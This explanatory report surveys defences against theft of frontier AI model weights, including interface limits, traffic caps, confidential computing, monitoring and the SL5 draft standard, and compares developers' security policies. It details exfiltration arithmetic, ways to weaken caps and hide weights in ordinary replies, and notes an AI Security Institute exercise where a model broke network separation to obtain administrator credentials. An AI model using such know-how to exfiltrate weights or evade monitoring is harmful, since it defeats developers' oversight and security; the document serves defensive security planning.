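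Delaying updates also delays security fixes, and attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure. A company can exempt urgent security fixes from the delay, but an attacker may then label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone has to inspect exempted updates before installing them.

### Narrow interfaces to the weights

Most staff need to query a model but don't need access to its weights. A narrow interface lets them send requests while a small, well-protected service handles the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that other applications also reach the model this way. An attacker who takes over such an application with a zero-day can misuse the model but must still break the interface to copy the weights.

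Limiting who can read the weights also leaves fewer people to bribe or deceive. If each employee has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, as in Nevo's example, reducing the number with access from 50 to five raises the chance of no leak from 36% to about 90%. Anthropic's plans include temporary access that a colleague must approve, and research tools that do not expose the weights. Most of the burden falls on researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need more than its answers.

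The interface itself leaks some information about the model. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed in 2024 that they could recover a model's exact final layer from its answers. An attacker can also train another model to imitate the answers, though such copies usually perform significantly worse than the original. Limiting the number of requests slows both methods.

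### Limits on outgoing traffic

A cap on outgoing traffic limits theft however the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reason: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits a second the copy takes

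16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

At one megabit a second, it takes about 185 days.

A thief can reduce the time needed to copy out a model's weights by compressing them. Storing 16-bit weights in four bits each cuts the transfer time by a factor of four. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, making it about 14 times smaller. They then retrained the compressed copy to repair the damage, which a thief could do after the theft, without time pressure. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

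| Cap on outgoing traffic | 16 bits per weight (2 TB) | 4 bits per weight | 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.6 days | 32 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 13 days |

The last column may be too pessimistic for the defender. When Brown and colleagues compressed a seven-billion-parameter model to about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score on the same test fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they retrained it on much less text. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Some developers have already made the easier reductions in size. Kimi K3's files, for example, take about 4.5 bits per parameter.

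A strict cap on outbound data is hard to combine with a popular public service. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day need about 278 megabits a second in total. At that speed, a thief with use of the whole connection could take two terabytes in 16 hours.

A developer can make most of that connection useless to a thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a rule that every message leaving an inference server must answer an incoming request. If the developer also checks the format of each answer, the thief has to open accounts and hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking replies. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control 0.2% of the accounts and hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The thief could then extract about 56 kilobits a second, so stealing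 two terabytes would take nine years.

Images weaken this defence because they are much larger than text. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who compresses a 1.8-trillion-parameter model 32-fold. On their figures, stealing it would take about 188 days through text alone, but under four days if each account also received one image a day. That much compression would probably damage the model, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about eight percentage points on MMLU at slightly lower compression.

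*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using compression to defend against weight theft, since ordinary text compresses far more easily than weights do. In its strictest design, the most capable model sends only short, bit-limited answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply. The servers holding the most valuable weights could then have a much lower cap on outgoing data.

Several other things can weaken a cap:

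- **Many exits.** Ten connections with a cap of one megabit each allow ten megabits in total. The administrators' network and the links to other data centres also count.
- **Long stays.** The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days. At one megabit a second, that is long enough to copy 4.2 terabytes, so a 2-terabyte model would need a cap of about 0.47 megabits. If the thief stored the weights in four bits each, the cap would have to be about 0.12.
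- **Software control.** An attacker with a zero-day in the firewall may be able to raise a limit that the firewall enforces. A limit built into the hardware is harder to change.
- **Physical removal.** Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough for a pocket, and no network cap affects it.

A cap also does little to protect small secrets. Thiergart points out that a valuable training technique may be only a few lines of code. A cap does not prevent sabotage either, because an attacker needs to get only a small amount of malicious code in.

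Brown and colleagues also tested changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made the thief's job only 3–10% harder. Rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, was easier to undo than they had hoped. A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was made worked best. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark could help a developer identify a stolen copy and find the machine it came from, but it cannot prevent the theft.

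### Confidential computing

Confidential computing extends encryption to data in use, including model weights that would otherwise sit unprotected in memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and the system also encrypts data travelling to and between the GPUs. Before the GPU releases its keys, the hardware must prove which chips and software are running, a step called attestation.

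When the inference server runs inside a protected area, an intruder who takes over the host with an unknown kernel flaw should see only encrypted data. The protection fails if the flaw is in the inference server itself, because that program can read the weights.

Researchers have also attacked the protection itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, cites three attacks on memory that appeared at a leading security conference in 2025 and 2026. BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker tamper with encrypted contents. TEE.fail, which uses a device on the connection between the processor and its memory, recovered attestation keys with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with such keys can make an unprotected machine look protected.

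These three attacks require physical access to the hardware, so they matter most to a developer that rents servers or worries about data-centre staff. A remote attacker is more likely to use attacks that need only control of the host's software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites two from 2025, Heracles against AMD's system and TDXploit against Intel's. Confidential computing is therefore useful as an extra defence against a zero-day in the host, but a poor choice as the only one.

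### Monitoring that assumes a breach

A developer who doesn't know the exploit can still assume that an intruder is already inside and look for what the intruder must eventually do, such as reading the weights or sending out unusual amounts of data. Inference servers are relatively easy to watch because they do one job, although their workload varies enough to hide some activity. Anthropic's 2024 plans include fake model weights as bait. No employee has a reason to open them, so any access is suspicious.

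Monitoring and traffic caps strengthen each other, because a slower theft gives monitoring more time to catch it. Suppose monitoring has a 1% chance of catching a thief on any day. A 44-hour theft would go unnoticed about 98% of the time, but a 185-day theft only 16% of the time. If the thief shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the 185-day theft takes 46 days and goes unnoticed 63% of the time.

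The response also has to be quick. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its systems flagging dangerous behaviour by a model. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If it took the same hour to stop a theft of model weights, a thief copying 100 megabits a second would get 45 gigabytes, about 2% of a 2-terabyte model. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

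Monitoring fails when an intruder's actions look like normal work, or when staff explain away an alert, as OpenAI's did in June 2026. An intruder may also turn off the monitoring software or delete its logs. Keeping copies on a separate system for more than a year would make the logs harder to destroy.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these measures into a design for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The March 2026 draft mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

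The whole network would have no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights would stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run there, and hardware would cap the traffic leaving each enclave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. Traffic between sites on the wider network would pass through encryption devices from at least two suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose it.

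The physical rules resemble those for rooms that hold government secrets. They would ban wireless devices, require shielding to block stray signals, and forbid anyone from being alone with the equipment. The AI chips would also have to prevent the host computer from accessing their memory, even if an attacker had full control of the host. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on the processor beside them. Commercial chipmakers also do not promise protection against physical attacks.

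Signing each piece of code might not be enough, because an attacker could combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues found no current commercial chip that prevents this. They also don't give a number for the traffic cap, because the right value depends on the model's size. They are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they acknowledge that current tools cannot reliably detect malicious training data from a skilled attacker.

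A developer could not serve the public from this network, so a model that answers customers over the internet would need other protection. The draft is meant for a company whose best model is most valuable for the company's own research.

### What developers say they protect against

The published policies of three leading developers promise much less than SL5.

| Developer | Main protection today | Intended attackers | If a model could automate AI research |
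|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own "ASL-3" standard or better | Non-state groups | About SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Google, April 2026 | "Security Level 2+" for models with certain dangerous abilities | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI, 2026 framework | Encryption, several people's approval for access, restricted outgoing traffic | No grade of attacker named | – |

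Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections that the company introduced in 2025. Anthropic defined their security component as strong protection against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from people tricking the public version. That reasoning is weaker when the attacker is a state, which may want the model for itself and can recruit one of those few employees.

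*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that ASL-3 includes a limit on outgoing traffic, but Anthropic has not said publicly what the limit is. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic has also begun two "moonshot" research projects to find unusual ways to resist the best-resourced attackers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains why the company does not aim for a higher security level for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. Google accepts that states may want these models, but judges that better defences elsewhere would reduce the harm, so the benefit of stricter security probably does not justify the loss of innovation. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, but can accept a lower level if it judges existing security adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework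 v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises this reliance on internal judgement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security measures but not attackers, so it is hard to tell whether the company expects the measures to stop a criminal group or a state. None of the three developers promises to prevent a leading state from stealing its current weights. Their security may be better than they promise, since they have good reason to keep details secret. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3.

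### What outsiders have tested

Containers and confidential computing have had the most public testing, and researchers have broken both repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy exercise also tested network separation, which GPT-6.2 Astra overcame in every completed run, though under conditions that favoured the attacker. The goal was to obtain an administrator's credentials, so the exercise did not measure whether a traffic cap would have stopped a large model from being moved out of the network.

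OpenAI's framework lists outside audits, simulated attacks and security certificates but gives no results. Such audits mostly check whether a company has certain controls and follows them, rather than whether skilled attackers can get past them. In 2024, Anthropic planned to hire outside teams to simulate insider and supply-chain attacks. No outside team appears to have published an attempt to get real frontier weights past a hardware traffic cap, and nobody has tested the complete SL5 design.

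### Whether strict isolation slows research too much

The main objection to strict isolation is that it slows researchers down. They could not run commands interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code would need to be tested and signed first. Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible. Thiergart herself thinks that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

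OpenAI's experience supports the objection. While it strengthened its research systems in summer 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It said the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic raises the related problem that if a careful developer slows down alone, less careful ones may take the lead.

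Thiergart and colleagues reply that the strictest rules should apply only where the weights are. Researchers and AI agents could still try new code quickly elsewhere on the isolated network. This would help people who design experiments more than those who fine-tune models or study their internal workings, because the latter need the weights. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the rules would slow that work.

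Preparing early could also reduce disruption. OpenAI had to pause work and move it piece by piece after a break-in, whereas a developer that planned its buildings and chips in advance could move on its own schedule. To address the competitive problem, Anthropic says that if it has strong evidence that all its rivals have made their most capable models safe, it will match their overall protections, even if it must delay its own work. This condition leaves each developer waiting for evidence about the others.

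A developer cannot safely wait for an attack before starting to upgrade its defences. The SL5 design allows six months for the move to SL5, even when the buildings and chips are ready. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a developer that started only when its own model became dangerous might finish just as attackers got a similar model.
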